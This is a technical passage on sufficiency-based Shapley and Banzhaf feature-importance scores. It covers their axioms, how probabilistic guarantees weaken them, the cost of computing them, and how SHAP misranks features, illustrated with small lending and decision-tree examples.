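A value of 0 or 1 doesn't show how close an insufficient set of features is to being sufficient. A set that rules out all but one of the inputs that would change the prediction counts as losing, just like a set that rules out none. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, give insufficient sets partial credit for ruling out some of these inputs.

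In their example, the first and third features can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the second can be 0 or 1. The model predicts 1 for the input (2, 1, 2). Changing any one feature does not affect the prediction, but changing two can reverse it.

| Features changed | Number of inputs that reverse the prediction |
|---|---|
| First and second | 1 |
| First and third | 4 |
| Second and third | 2 |

Any two features are sufficient, so the strict game is majority rule among three equal players and each feature gets 1/3. The new value function instead counts the inputs in every row where the coalition fixes at least one of the row's two features. For example, fixing the third feature rules out 4 + 2 = 6 of the seven inputs.

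In each row, the Shapley and Banzhaf averages both split the credit equally between the two features. Apart from a constant factor, the first feature scores 1/2 + 4/2 = 2.5, the second 1/2 + 2/2 = 1.5, and the third 4/2 + 2/2 = 3. The tie disappears, and the third feature ranks highest because fixing it rules out the most inputs.

The figures depend partly on how many values a feature can take. If the data split one of the third feature's other values in two, that feature would have more ways to reverse the prediction, though the model would behave as before. Huang and colleagues' program uses proportions instead of raw counts. For a decision tree, the scores take polynomial time to compute, because the relevant sets come directly from the paths through the tree.

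The 2026 guide by Naudot and colleagues helps readers choose between these indices by comparing the axioms they satisfy. One of its tests, "success", requires at least one feature to have a non-zero score whenever the game is not trivial. The Shapley and Banzhaf values can fail this test, as in the hall switches example, but they pass it in every monotone game, and therefore in every game built on sufficiency.

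Another test, "counterfactuality", requires a score's sign to match the effect of removing that feature from the full set. Sufficiency scores can fail this test because smoke and heat, for example, get 1/2 each, yet the alarm is still guaranteed if either one is removed. The test suits such cases poorly, since passing it would mean giving no credit to two causes that are each enough alone.

The guide also covers scores based on how many features are known, regardless of which ones. For the applicant with a job, a home and savings, no single feature is sufficient, two of the three possible pairs are, and all three features together are. The Shapley version therefore gives 0 to the first feature learned, 2/3 to the second and 1/3 to the third. A bank could use such scores to judge how many facts it usually needs to collect.

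However, the guide wrongly describes the Banzhaf index as a generalisation of the Shapley-Shubik index to unequal voting rights. Shapley and Shubik had already applied their own index to unequal votes in 1954. The two indices differ in how they weight coalitions, so a reader who relied on the guide's description would choose between them for the wrong reason. The guide also does not specify the value function, which Létoffé and colleagues identify as the source of the problem with SHAP.

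### Guarantees over unlikely inputs

A single absurd input can prevent a set of features from being sufficient. If a lending program would refuse a 150-year-old with an excellent record, a set must include age to guarantee a loan, so age becomes relevant for every successful applicant.

One reply is to exclude impossible inputs, but this brings back the earlier dispute about correlated features. Suppose again that the bank lends only to people with a job and a home, and that the homeowners are exactly the people with savings. When all combinations of features are counted, {job, home} is the only minimal sufficient set and savings score zero. {job, savings} also becomes sufficient if only the combinations found among real applicants are counted, and savings then score 1/6 even though the program ignores them.

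Another reply is to accept a set of features that guarantees the prediction with high probability. Biradar and colleagues mention this option, which gives smaller sets but allows some exceptions. However, it can destroy the property that made the scores well behaved, which is that adding a feature never turns a winning set into a losing one. The probability that the lamp is dark is 81 per cent when nothing is known, but 62.5 per cent when the switch is known to be on. If the threshold is 80 per cent, the empty set wins and adding the switch makes it lose, so the game is no longer simple and the switch can get a non-zero score.

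The strict version is therefore most useful where a single exception matters, such as in a safety system or a model that someone may try to attack. It is less useful for ordinary lending decisions, because its guarantee covers many combinations of features that no applicant will ever have.

### The cost of checking

Proving that a set of features is sufficient means proving that no values of the other features would change the prediction. For neural networks and large groups of trees, researchers do this with general-purpose logic and optimisation solvers, which can take a very long time in the worst case. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is thought to be harder in general than the NP-complete problems. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing sufficiency-based Shapley scores is NP-hard for the logical circuits on which exact SHAP scores take polynomial time.

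Sufficiency is much easier to check in some models. In a decision tree, a set is sufficient if every leaf compatible with it gives the same prediction. In a monotone model such as the bank's, one run is enough. For example, a job and savings guarantee a loan if the bank still lends when the home is set to "no".

Sampling random orders of the features can replace the full count of coalitions. Once a set of fixed features guarantees the prediction, fixing more features keeps the guarantee, so a program can find the pivot in an order of 50 features by binary search, in about six checks. Estimating one feature's score to within 0.01 would take 18,400 orders, or about 110,000 checks. That is practical for a tree or a scorecard, but probably not for a large neural network. An estimated score of zero does not prove that a feature is irrelevant.

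### Small models and odd rules

The published examples of misranking mostly have two to four features. The survey of four-feature functions gives every function equal weight, including many that nobody would use. Only 166 of the 65,534 are monotone, as a sensible scorecard would be. The largest exact comparison by Huang and Marques-Silva used models with six to ten features, but it tested whether the SHAP software ranks features in the same order as exact SHAP scores. The software matched the exact order for only 113 of 3,200 inputs. This is evidence against the software's estimates on those models, not against the definition of the scores.

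*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) answers the point about size by proving that misranking occurs among yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. The proof does not show how common misranking is. Measuring that in large trained models would require exact SHAP scores, which Létoffé and colleagues consider feasible only for very simple models.

An ordinary scorecard can misrank features too, which is a better answer to the objection that the rules are odd. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a job and at least one of three assets: a home, savings or a pension. This rule is the game [4; 3, 1, 1, 1]. The bank refuses an applicant who has a job but none of the assets. If all combinations are equally likely, the job's SHAP score is 17/64 and each missing asset's is −15/64. The job has the largest score, although the missing assets alone guarantee the refusal.

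In the sufficiency game, the job scores zero and each missing asset scores 1/3. These scores are more useful to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused. But the job's positive SHAP score is also correct, because the job did improve the applicant's chances. A score of zero would not show this to someone deciding whether to keep the job.
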